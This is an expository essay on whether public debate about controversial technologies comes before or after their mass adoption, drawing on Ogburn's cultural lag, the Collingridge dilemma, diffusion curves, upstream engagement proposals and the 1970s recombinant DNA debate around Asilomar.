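# Does public deliberation on controversial technologies come before or after mass adoption?

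## What counts as public deliberation, and what counts as mass adoption

Societies have debated some technologies while they were still rare, and others only after they became widespread. People who study technology policy disagree about which order is usual and which is better. The question is practical because governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence while its use spreads. Five histories are relevant: the car, social media, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body), genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

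Whether deliberation came before or after adoption depends largely on which two events one compares. In Britain, the Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of at least three for any self-propelled vehicle on a public road, with one of them walking ahead carrying a red flag. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from 1900 to 1925. *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024) reads both laws as signs of early distrust. The British law came after the first steam vehicles were on the roads, but more than half a century before an ordinary family could own a car.

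Guitton and colleagues divide the history of a regulated technology into five phases: laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and cool-off. The technology is already in use during laissez-faire, so debate follows first use by definition. This suits their purpose of explaining why politicians take up a technology at all. But their scheme cannot be used to test whether debate comes before or after adoption, because it assumes the order. That test needs definitions of the stages that leave the order open.

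### Five stages of debate

*Expert warning* is concern among specialists or officials before most people have heard of the technology. It usually leaves written records, so a historian can date it separately from any consequences. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a precedent. Its case studies of environmental, workplace and consumer hazards had to date the early warnings and then trace how people used or ignored them.

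*Public controversy* is wide disagreement, visible in the press, polls, protests, courts or elections. *Organised deliberation* is a process that someone sets up to weigh arguments and advise or decide, such as a public inquiry or a citizens' panel. A *binding decision* is a law, referendum, licence rule or moratorium that people must obey. A *settlement* is a set of rules that the main parties accept, or have stopped trying to overturn, even if some still disagree.

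These stages need not occur in that order. A regulator can license a technology that no newspaper has mentioned, and an inquiry can open years after the law it examines. There is some evidence that official effort closely follows public concern, at least in the United States. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Anthony Downs's idea that public attention to domestic problems rises and falls in a regular cycle. It found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the height of public concern. Such activity still falls some way short of a binding rule.

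### Why a poll is not deliberation and a law is not a settlement

An opinion poll can show when a public controversy occurred, but not whether the public deliberated, because many respondents have barely thought about the question. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes how the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions two years apart. The results looked roughly as they would if a small group never changed its answers and a much larger group answered at random. Converse called these seemingly random answers "non-attitudes".

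Luskin and colleagues propose the Deliberative Poll as a remedy. It is meant to show what people would think if they knew more and had thought harder. They ran the first one, on crime, in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned a random national sample of 869 people, and 301 of them came for a weekend. The participants received balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups under trained moderators, and questioned experts and members of Parliament. They worked for about ten and a half hours over Saturday and Sunday, then filled in the same questionnaire again.

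People's answers can change a lot after deliberation. In a South Korean Deliberative Poll of 2011, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the share who wanted the country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%, and support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Such shifts do not prove the later view right, and the design has weaknesses. The Manchester participants chose to attend, and Luskin and colleagues call the method a quasi-experiment because it lacks a randomly assigned control group. But a shift of 35 points shows that considered judgement can differ from the result of a headline poll. Only a few hundred people took part, and a country can hold an organised deliberation that most of its citizens never hear about, so the date of a citizens' panel is weak evidence of when the wider public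 made up its mind.

A controversy can also continue after a law passes. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, follows major American reforms after their passage and finds that some last, while opponents quietly reverse or erode others. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, reports that the US Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, and that the chance then drops sharply. One reason is that a law creates groups with a stake in keeping it. Ten years without repeal is therefore a usable rough test of whether a law is settled, though it comes from one legislature and covers only one way of undoing a law. Opponents can also amend a law, cut its funding or weaken it by administrative action, and a law under that kind of attack is not settled even if it survives. After winning the 2016 elections, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance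 law, but they did cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero.

Settlement does not require agreement either. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) notes that "closure" can mean either the final resolution of a controversy or an end that stops short of resolution or truth. Settlement, as defined above, includes both. The distinction matters for disputes like the one over adding fluoride to drinking water, which Martin and Richards (1995) use as a running example in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*. They describe a common approach that divides such a dispute into a controversy over knowledge, which scientific tests can end, and a social controversy over matters such as who may decide to treat a whole town's water, which may persist indefinitely. If settlement required unanimity, hardly any technology would reach it, and the claim that agreement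 comes late would be trivially true.

### How adoption spreads

*First use* is a technology's first real application outside the laboratory. *Mass adoption* means the technology has reached a stated share of the relevant people, firms, farmland or output. This report uses two thresholds, 10% and 50%.

Between those points, adoption of most technologies speeds up and then slows down. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives the classic account of this pattern. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding maize bred by crossing different strains, came into substantial commercial use in the United States in the early 1930s. In almost every region, its share of the corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly while farmers doubted the new seed, rapidly as they became convinced, and slowly again as it neared its final level. Such a curve can be summarized by its start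 date, steepness and ceiling.

The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve. *Adoption Speed in India* (1992), on the spread of high-yielding wheat, writes it in this form:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−a − bt))

F(t) is the share of the wheat area under the new varieties in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption, and a is a constant that shifts the whole curve earlier or later. "Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The curve is steepest when it reaches half its ceiling, at t = −a/b. Climbing from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln(9)/b years, or about 2.2/b, where ln is the natural logarithm.

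That interval matters a good deal for the timing of debate. Suppose that visible use provokes a controversy at the 10% mark, and that an inquiry and a law together take five years. If b is 0.25, adoption reaches half of all eventual users almost nine years after the 10% mark, so the law passes before then. If b is 1, adoption reaches that level in a little over two years, well before the law passes. Griliches found differences of this order between American regions, with the fastest adoption in and around Iowa and the slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

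A logistic curve never reaches zero, so someone has to choose the point at which adoption "begins". Griliches chose the point when hybrids covered 10% of the acreage. Parts of Iowa reached it in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948. This threshold is a convention, but not an arbitrary one, because ranking districts by the date they reached it gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93) as ranking them by the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old seed there. Levinson, in *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, applies two common rules for the start of rapid growth to a single invented curve, and gets early 2006 from one and early 2008 from the other. Two writers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a 2007 law came before or after "takeoff", so Levinson asks authors to state which rule they use.

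A more serious caveat comes from *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which draws on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. It finds that the logistic curve fails when one measures how intensively people use a technology rather than whether they have it. The curve still describes growth in the number of users well, but recorded figures are safer than a fitted curve for dating when a technology reached 10% or 50% adoption.

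### A share of what?

The right denominator for an adoption rate depends on who decides to adopt. For a car or a social media account, that is a household or a person, so the natural measure is the share of households or people with at least one.

For a crop, the adopter is a farmer, and adoption can be measured by the share of farmers who have tried it or the share of land planted with it. When Iowa farmers first tried hybrid seed, almost none planted all their corn with it, so the share of farmers was higher than the share of land. Opponents who worry about the number of farms will therefore date mass adoption earlier than ecologists who worry about acreage.

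A clinic must offer IVF before any patient can choose it, and every fertility clinic in a country may offer it while only a few births in a hundred result from it. IVF would then be widespread among clinics but not among births. Decisions about nuclear power are even further from individual users, because the state often makes them. Share of electricity is a better measure of nuclear adoption than a count of countries with at least one reactor, which treats a country with a single plant like one that runs mostly on nuclear electricity. *Technology Diffusion* (2022) points out more generally that counting the countries where a technology is present does not capture how intensively they use it, and describes such counts as most informative for the period up to about 1900.

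Some technologies level off before everyone adopts them. By 1959 hybrid corn had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of the acreage in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where it was unprofitable on poor land. The 10% and 50% markers are shares of the whole population concerned, not of eventual adopters, so a technology that levels off at 30% never reaches the 50% marker. Any debate about it would count as coming before 50% adoption, however late it happened, so only first use and the 10% marker are informative in such cases.

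### Lead and lag

Subtracting the year of a debate stage from the year of an adoption stage shows which came first. A positive result is a *lead*, the number of years by which debate came before adoption. A negative result is a *lag*.

In a hypothetical case, chemists warn in 1957 about the fumes from a new home heating fuel, and the first household uses it in 1960. The fuel reaches 10% of households in 1971 and 50% in 1980. Newspapers start covering the fumes in 1974 after a family dies, a public inquiry takes place in 1977, and parliament passes a safety law in 1979. The industry fights the law until it gives up in 1991.

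| Stage of debate | Against first use (1960) | Against 10% (1971) | Against 50% (1980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warning (1957) | 3-year lead | 14-year lead | 23-year lead |
| Public controversy (1974) | 14-year lag | 3-year lag | 6-year lead |
| Organised deliberation (1977) | 17-year lag | 6-year lag | 3-year lead |
| Binding decision (1979) | 19-year lag | 8-year lag | 1-year lead |
| Settlement (1991) | 31-year lag | 20-year lag | 11-year lag |

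Accurate dates can be cited to show either that societies debate in advance or that they debate too late. The chemists of 1957 and the inquiry that finished before half the country had the fuel support the first view, while the second is supported by the 14 years between the first house and the first headlines and the 11 years between majority use and the end of the dispute. Some of the entries depend on how adoption is defined. If the 50% mark referred to homes that had ever tried the fuel, it might fall in 1978, and the law would come a year after it instead of a year before. The long gaps would remain under any reasonable definition, so they deserve more weight.

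### The competing views

Two of the main views concern what usually happens. One is that people start to argue in earnest only when a technology is common enough to affect them, and that rules come later still. The other is that neither debate nor adoption comes first, because use and rules keep changing each other and no single date separates them. Two more views concern what ought to happen. Some people think debate should come first, ideally while research and design choices are still open. Others think society should try the technology first and correct the harms that actually appear. It is consistent to believe that debate usually comes after adoption but should come before it, as many advocates of early public involvement seem to.

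Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can know a technology's harms early. The Collingridge dilemma holds that people know too little at first to control a technology well, and that by the time they know enough, it is hard to control. If early warnings were often specific and correct, the first half of the dilemma would be weaker and the case for early debate stronger. One correct warning is not enough to show this, since specialists may have issued a dozen others that were wrong.

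People also disagree about whether late debate can still change a technology or how people use it. Those who want experience to come first need this to be possible, because they rely on correcting problems afterward. The useful evidence is a binding decision, made after adoption passed 50%, that changed the technology or its use rather than ratifying what already existed.

The sides also disagree about whether early debate helps or obstructs. Early debate may reveal a flaw while it is still easy to fix, or it may let opponents stop a technology that would have proved safe in use. This is the hardest of these disputes to resolve from history, because a country that blocks a technology early gains little experience of the harms it avoided or the benefits it gave up.

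## The view that debate lags behind adoption, and the objection that neither comes first

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the lag view its best-known name, "cultural lag". Ogburn distinguished a society's material culture, such as its houses, factories and machines, from its "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. Inventions usually change the material culture first, and for some years people still live by rules that suited the old conditions. Brinkman and Brinkman point out that the economist Thorstein Veblen also used the idea.

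Ogburn tested the idea on American compensation for accidents at work, so he dated debate by when it produced a binding decision. An injured worker could sue an employer for negligence, which worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry made accidents common, and lawsuits were a poor way to handle them. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, liability insurers paid out on about one reported injury in eight. Ogburn had no accident figures for 1870, so he applied the 1913 death rate, roughly one per thousand a year, to the 3.5 million or so men then working in manufacturing, trade and transport, and estimated 3,500 deaths. He concluded that the country had needed automatic compensation since some time between 1850 and 1870. No state had such a law in force before 1910, and most industrial states had one by 1915, a lag of about half a century.

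This differs slightly from the lag in the previous section because Ogburn's interval starts when he judged that the law should have changed, a date he admitted was hard to fix. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. That is a fair criticism of the starting date, but it doesn't affect the comparison between countries, which is more informative. Germany adopted workers' compensation in 1884, about thirty years before most American states, so industrial machinery alone cannot explain the American delay. Ogburn's explanations were mostly social. For example, many state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the law had to win over a wider society that did not suffer the injuries.

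### Collingridge's argument

Ogburn accepted that a society could adapt in advance, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the prediction is not available. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning in detail. Avoiding a technology's harms requires two things: someone must know that the harms exist or will exist, and it must still be possible to change the technology. Collingridge held that societies seldom have both at once:

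1. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects well enough to justify controlling it.
2. The effects become visible when many people use it.
3. The same wide use entrenches it.
4. By the time people know what to change, change is therefore costly and slow.

The first premise is that even more research could not reveal many of a technology's effects early on. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), explains that many effects appear only after firms build a technology into products and people rearrange their behaviour around it. Tests on a prototype cannot reveal these effects, which do not exist yet. Collingridge's example was the car, whose later effects on air quality nobody could have forecast in 1908.

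The conclusion is also more modest than many summaries of it. Collingridge wrote that late control is "costly and slow", and that control is often, but not always, impossible. His argument is about control, so applying it to debate takes a further step. Before a technology has any effects, people can object to it on principle and specialists can warn about it. The dilemma implies only that debate informed by experience, and the binding decisions that depend on such evidence, will come late.

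Defenders of the lag view can point to incentives as well as ignorance. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. The people who gain therefore have more reason to organise early than the people who will lose. He also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), who argued that when nobody knows how much exploitation a fishery or other natural resource can bear, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates, and overuse follows. If that is right, rules would often come late even where early knowledge was fairly good.

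### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge used "entrenchment" mainly for the growing interdependence of technologies. Engines, refineries and filling stations are all designed for a particular fuel, so replacing the fuel means altering all of them. Owners, workers and users also come to depend on the technology and will defend it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling show that he described several other obstacles, which later writers tend to leave out.

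He called one of them the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so demand rises as forecast, which seems to justify building more. Investing in efficiency looks risky throughout, although the planners' own decisions partly cause the growth in demand.

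Competition also narrows the choice. Once rival firms or countries all expect the same technology to win, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Fear of falling behind is enough to make them do this, even if none of them believes the technology is the best option available.

Experts can protect an established technology from criticism, especially when its owners or the government commission their work. Collingridge's example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Unlike the other obstacles, this one affects knowledge. Wide use should reveal a technology's harms, but it may not if the people who measure the harms depend on the industry that causes them.

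The last obstacle is scale, because technologies that come in large units, take long to build, cost a lot up front and need specialised infrastructure are slow to correct. Collingridge studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large units can be cheaper to run if all goes well, but a mistake in one takes years to discover and ties up a great deal of money.

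### The remedies that later writers leave out

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. Instead, he looked for ways to make late correction less expensive. He argued that societies should keep several technical options open and prefer decisions that they can correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and put it right at little expense. He also wanted smaller units, technologies whose performance suffers little from error, less deference to experts, and continued public scrutiny of technologies already in wide use. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) likewise interprets him as both the author and a critic of the dilemma.

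Genus and Stirling find that researchers on "responsible innovation", a movement to build public values into research, cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Many of them use it to justify upstream engagement, reasoning that the public should be involved early because late control is difficult. This reasoning needs a further assumption, because under the first half of the dilemma early participants will not know enough either. Collingridge expected debate to continue after adoption, and wanted technologies that late debate could still affect.

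A hypothetical example shows the cost and benefit of flexibility. A town can heat its homes with one large plant for £100 million, or with ten small ones at £12 million each, £120 million in all. It would build the small plants one at a time and discover any fatal design flaw after the second. If the design is sound, the small plants cost £20 million more. If it is flawed, the town loses £24 million instead of £100 million, saving £76 million. If p is the chance of a flaw, the small plants have the lower expected cost when 76p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 21%.

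Croy's main objection is that nobody can estimate p. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it or of failing to. Flexibility costs money, and without some prediction nobody can decide how much to spend on it. Mistakes may be trivial, and sometimes speed matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the aim should be to keep the desirable ones, which also requires foresight.

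This objection refutes the idea that corrigibility can replace prediction altogether, but it is weaker against the practical advice. People know a plant's size, price and construction time before they build it, and Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as relying on lessons from similar past decisions. The town only needs to judge whether the risk, p, is well above or well below one in five, and the record of other untried designs may be enough for that. Croy's own position is similar. He argues that prediction comes in degrees, and that people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. When knowledge is scarce, he says, developers should pursue varied options and make sure that some are easy to correct.

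Genus and Stirling also object that Collingridge never explained who counts as affected by a technology or how such people could gain influence over powerful firms and ministries. His preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large and rapid changes.

### The pacing problem

In a more recent version of the lag view, the writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while legal and social systems change only step by step. Others call the resulting gap the "pacing problem". Some who favor allowing adoption before debate see this gap as a benefit because it leaves inventors free to experiment.

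On this view, many technologies are moving up the S-curve from 10% to 50% adoption in less time than before, but passing a rule is not getting any faster. Even a timely law can be ineffective because the technology has changed by the time it passes. Parson notes that researchers easily sidestepped clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Ogburn's case, however, fits poorly with the view that law moves slowly and steadily. After decades in which little happened, the number of American states with compensation acts in force rose from five at the beginning of 1912 to 40 by 1920. This may be an unusually fast example, because American states could copy one another, while a country writing the first law of its kind has nothing to copy. But it suggests that much of the delay can come before legislators take up a problem, and faster drafting would not shorten that part.

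### Which risks are easier to control

Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson reviews the following decades, mostly looking at environmental, health and safety risks, and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but far from uniform. He describes three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found harder to manage.

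| Type of risk | Examples | Early knowledge | Capacity for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Easier:* new technology, familiar kind of harm | Exhaust from burning fuel, known wastes | Good, because the same substances do the same harm | Established regulatory tools, though industries resist |
| *Easier:* rare disasters in complex systems | Nuclear plants, airliners, power grids | Weak, because severe failures are rare | Strong, with a limited number of skilled operators and layers of backup |
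| *Easier:* extreme risks from research itself | Early gene splicing, engineered flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak, with experts divided on whether the risk is real | Strong, through public funders and small research communities |
| *Harder:* newly discovered kind of harm | Smog, ozone depletion, acid rain | Absent until scientists find the mechanism | Weaker, because the discovery threatens established industries |
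| *Harder:* harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and social media, genetic enhancement of children | Weak, because it turns on later behaviour | Weaker, because rules must reach many users and may limit liberties |
| *Harder:* loosely defined fields under one name | Genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, AI | Weak, because the name covers unlike activities | Weaker, because rules are badly aimed or easy to evade |

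The familiar harms count against Collingridge's first premise. A factory may use a new process, but if it emits sulphur dioxide, regulators already know the gas's effects. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table." In the complex systems and the research cases, the first premise holds but the later ones fail. Nobody could calculate the risks well, but so few people or organisations carried out the activity that authorities could still impose heavy precautions.

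Parson also disputes how far wide use weakens control. Regulation often comes late even for familiar risks, and he gives the example of the millions of dirty cars that were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. "But control does catch up," he writes. People who want controls often lose the first round or two. As the technology spreads, the harm becomes harder to dismiss as too small to matter, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Growth therefore strengthens both the case for control and the opposition to it, and which effect wins will vary. Parson counts these cases as successes only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs before the rules are in place.

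He surveys a wide range of cases but does not count successes and failures. He says that his account is general, and that his types overlap and leave out some risks. He also concedes that humanity may have been lucky in the research cases. The survey has enough clear counterexamples to refute the claim that late control always fails, but it cannot show how often late control succeeds.

Most of the newly discovered harms reached the political agenda soon after scientists identified the mechanism, as ozone depletion did in the 1970s. In these cases a scientific result triggered the political attention, and it could have come at any stage of the technology's adoption. Climate change is an exception. Parson writes that scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it became a political issue.

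Leaded petrol is a second case in which public debate lagged behind knowledge. Intense exposure to the additive drove refinery workers insane in the 1920s. Environmental History's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* recounts how Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale then warned that its widespread use would be a catastrophic mistake for public health. Kettering, a vice president of General Motors, and his allies replied that no other additive would work, which Hamilton and Henderson denied. Henderson told a conference that lead was as grave a menace to public health as infectious disease and that conditions would worsen only gradually, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The United States nevertheless chose leaded petrol in 1925. A dispute between a few specialists and a large industry hindered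 early control, and better forecasting might not have settled it.

### The objection that law and use shape each other

Some scholars dispute the claim that technology advances first and lawmakers struggle to catch up, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative." In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply her criticism of this narrative to AI. They argue that governments have had a leading role in producing the technology they supposedly lag behind. Since at least 2017, states have published AI strategies, paid for research and in some cases given tax breaks to AI companies. The United States issued a report on preparing for AI in 2016, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In their view, the law-lag narrative hides these choices and so keeps the public from debating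 them.

Ogburn's example supports them in a way that he did not emphasise. The law was active throughout the period in which he found it lagging. Courts in England in 1837 and in the United States in 1841 began to develop a defence that freed an employer from liability if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Judges also accepted that workers who took a job took on its ordinary risks. These binding decisions came before the period in which Ogburn thought compensation became necessary, and they protected industry while it grew. The law that protected workers came late, and a history that records only that law will make the state look more passive than it was.

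A related body of work, the social construction of technology, goes further and questions whether there is a fixed technology to debate. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set it out in 1984 using the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s exciting, while many women and older riders found it dangerous. These groups wanted different things, and makers tried many designs. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem and accepted the tyre only when they saw that it was faster. Pinch and Bijker therefore describe the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle as the outcome of a process from 1879 to 1898 in which users and critics took part. Such processes are hard to see in hindsight because the less successful alternatives have been filtered out, a point that FutureLearn, an online course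 provider, takes from MacKenzie and Wajcman (1985). The general view that society shapes technology now prevails among scholars, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, although public figures still tend to talk about AI as an independent force.

Some critics have accused Collingridge of the same mistake, treating technology as something outside society. According to Genus and Stirling, he replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His reply has some force, because the hedging circle and the deference to experts are both accounts of how institutions shape a technology. Neither would make sense if machines developed by themselves.

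The critics have a strong case against the idea that technology sets the pace and society merely reacts, but they have not shown that measured lags are illusory. A lag is the time between two dates, and it can be long even if the state paid for the invention. For example, Doezema and Frahm themselves report that the original proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, the category that includes ChatGPT, and that European legislators were still amending the draft to include it after ChatGPT had come into public use. Organised deliberation about AI began before ChatGPT was released, but binding European rules for general-purpose AI came afterwards.

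The bicycle case is harder to measure because a technology can change as it spreads, so the version that half the population uses may not be the one critics first complained about. A dispute over high-wheeled bicycles came before mass adoption of the safety bicycle and also helped to produce that design. The dates alone would show that the dispute came first, but not that the critics' complaints changed what people went on to adopt. To detect that kind of influence, historians have to record which version was in use at each date and who caused it to change.

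## The dispute over whether debate should come first

Critics could influence the bicycle because makers were still trying many designs. Supporters of *upstream engagement* want to create similar opportunities deliberately, by involving the public early. Their opponents would rather correct harms as they appear. Both sides accept that nobody can predict a new technology's effects well, so they disagree mainly about how to act despite that uncertainty.

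### Three proposals for early debate

The best-known case for upstream engagement is *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the British think tank Demos. Wilsdon and Willis complained that officials consulted the public only after companies and ministries had committed themselves to a technology, and then asked only about its risks. Their main example was GM Nation?, the British government's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops. They wanted people to discuss who needed a technology, who would own and control it, and whether something else would do the job better.

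Wilsdon and Willis wrote that a government may consult the public because it thinks consultation is right in a democracy, because it wants to win trust, or because it wants to make better decisions. They wanted consultation to improve decisions, and suspected that ministers wanted it to win trust. The government's 2004 science strategy promised upstream debate, but partly to keep public scepticism from holding back new technologies.

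Wilsdon and Willis's test case was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. They judged it about as far along in 2004 as biotechnology had been around 1980. In their plan for a national debate, ministers would explain beforehand how they meant to use the results but would not be bound by them. Citizens' juries and other panels would run long enough for people to change their minds, and participants' concerns would help set the research agenda. Organisers would bring some participants back as the technology developed, and Britain would take the findings into international negotiations. Wilsdon and Willis also wanted lay people on the boards that set research funding priorities.

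In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed making discussion part of the research. Social scientists would study similar technologies from the past, map which laboratories were doing what, and use surveys and media analysis to track what the public knew and feared. They would also draft a scenario for where a laboratory's work was heading. Researchers and lay people would discuss it and produce alternatives. The researchers might then choose a different question or application, and the social scientists would record whether the outcome was closer to one of the alternatives than to the original scenario.

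One of Guston and Sarewitz's examples is a plan to release tiny crystals that would trap air pollution. People might reasonably worry about breathing the crystals in, and chemists could learn this from an early conversation, before they had built anything. But the researchers would have to act on that worry, and nothing compels them to. The proposed test is also weak because it compares the outcome with a forecast. Even if the outcome differed from the forecast in the expected way, that would not show that the conversation caused the difference. Guston and Sarewitz planned to collect interviews and diaries, which would help, but a comparison with laboratories that held no such conversations would help more.

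Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out a broader framework, *responsible innovation*, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They ask researchers and funders to think through what might happen, examine their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion, and be able to change course as a result. Their example is a British project on cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Its engineers wanted to test their equipment by pumping water up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon. The research council funding the project would not release the money for the test until an independent panel had reviewed it.

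In June 2011 the panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but it asked for more work on how the team explained the project, how it would review later uses of the technology, and what the public thought. The council, which had to respond to these concerns, controlled the money. It postponed the test, and the researchers cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that created a possible conflict of interest. The panel's outstanding questions were mostly about what the experiment might lead to, though a critic can fairly object that all this effort went into stopping a spray of water.

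### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1978

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms, is usually cited as evidence that early debate is possible. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, traces concern about the research to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Microbiologists urged Berg to stop, and he stopped in early 1972. Many scientists entering the field had trained in chemistry and knew little about containing infectious organisms.

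By 1973 new enzymes had made it much easier to join DNA, and worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking other researchers to postpone two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the risks. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers generally complied.

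The scientists then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media. They had invited people who were doing or planning the research and people who could help to assess its hazards. According to Peterson, the journalists had to stay to the end before filing their stories. The organisers also invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. He could not come, and they turned down the junior researcher he suggested instead.

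The Asilomar organisers kept two subjects off the agenda, biological weapons and whether anyone should do this research at all. They feared that discussing weapons would provoke an alarmist reaction, as South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts, and argued that a 1972 treaty already dealt with the matter. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent three scientists to the conference, but was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. A broader group met in 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and its topics included biological weapons, according to Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

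The participants had a productive discussion of the topics they did cover. Some feared that any restriction would become permanent, and others that governments would ban the work if scientists seemed careless. According to Michigan Public (2025), lawyers at the meeting warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the scientists did not act. The participants resolved the deadlock by sorting experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each level. They also agreed to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

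The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. An earlier, looser draft had drawn protests from many biologists, including Berg. The guidelines were binding only on the agency's own staff and the researchers it funded.

People outside science had little say until the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the same evening that NIH announced its guidelines. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," Vellucci said. The city appointed a review board, which Peterson describes as seven residents from different neighbourhoods, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. If the board could not produce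 rules that the council would accept, the research faced a complete ban.

The board met in public twice a week through the autumn. Scientists explained their plans to it, and people with rival safety proposals debated them. In February 1977 the council allowed the research under an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other cities went through similar processes.

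Meanwhile, the research resumed, and Peterson reports no cases of material escaping from a laboratory. Scientists reviewed the hazards in workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that the feared "super pathogens" would not appear. NIH then relaxed the guidelines, permitting more experiments and moving others into lower risk categories.

The debate over recombinant DNA began years before the technology's first practical use. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. Human insulin from engineered bacteria, the first medicine made this way, went on sale in 1982, seven years after Asilomar and about five years after the Cambridge ordinance.

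It is harder to say whether the debate did any good. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response," according to the magazine Distillations. The worst fears turned out to be wrong. But part of the reassurance came from the weakened bacteria, which were developed as a result of the debate. The safety record therefore comes from research done with precautions, and cannot show that unrestricted research would have been equally safe.

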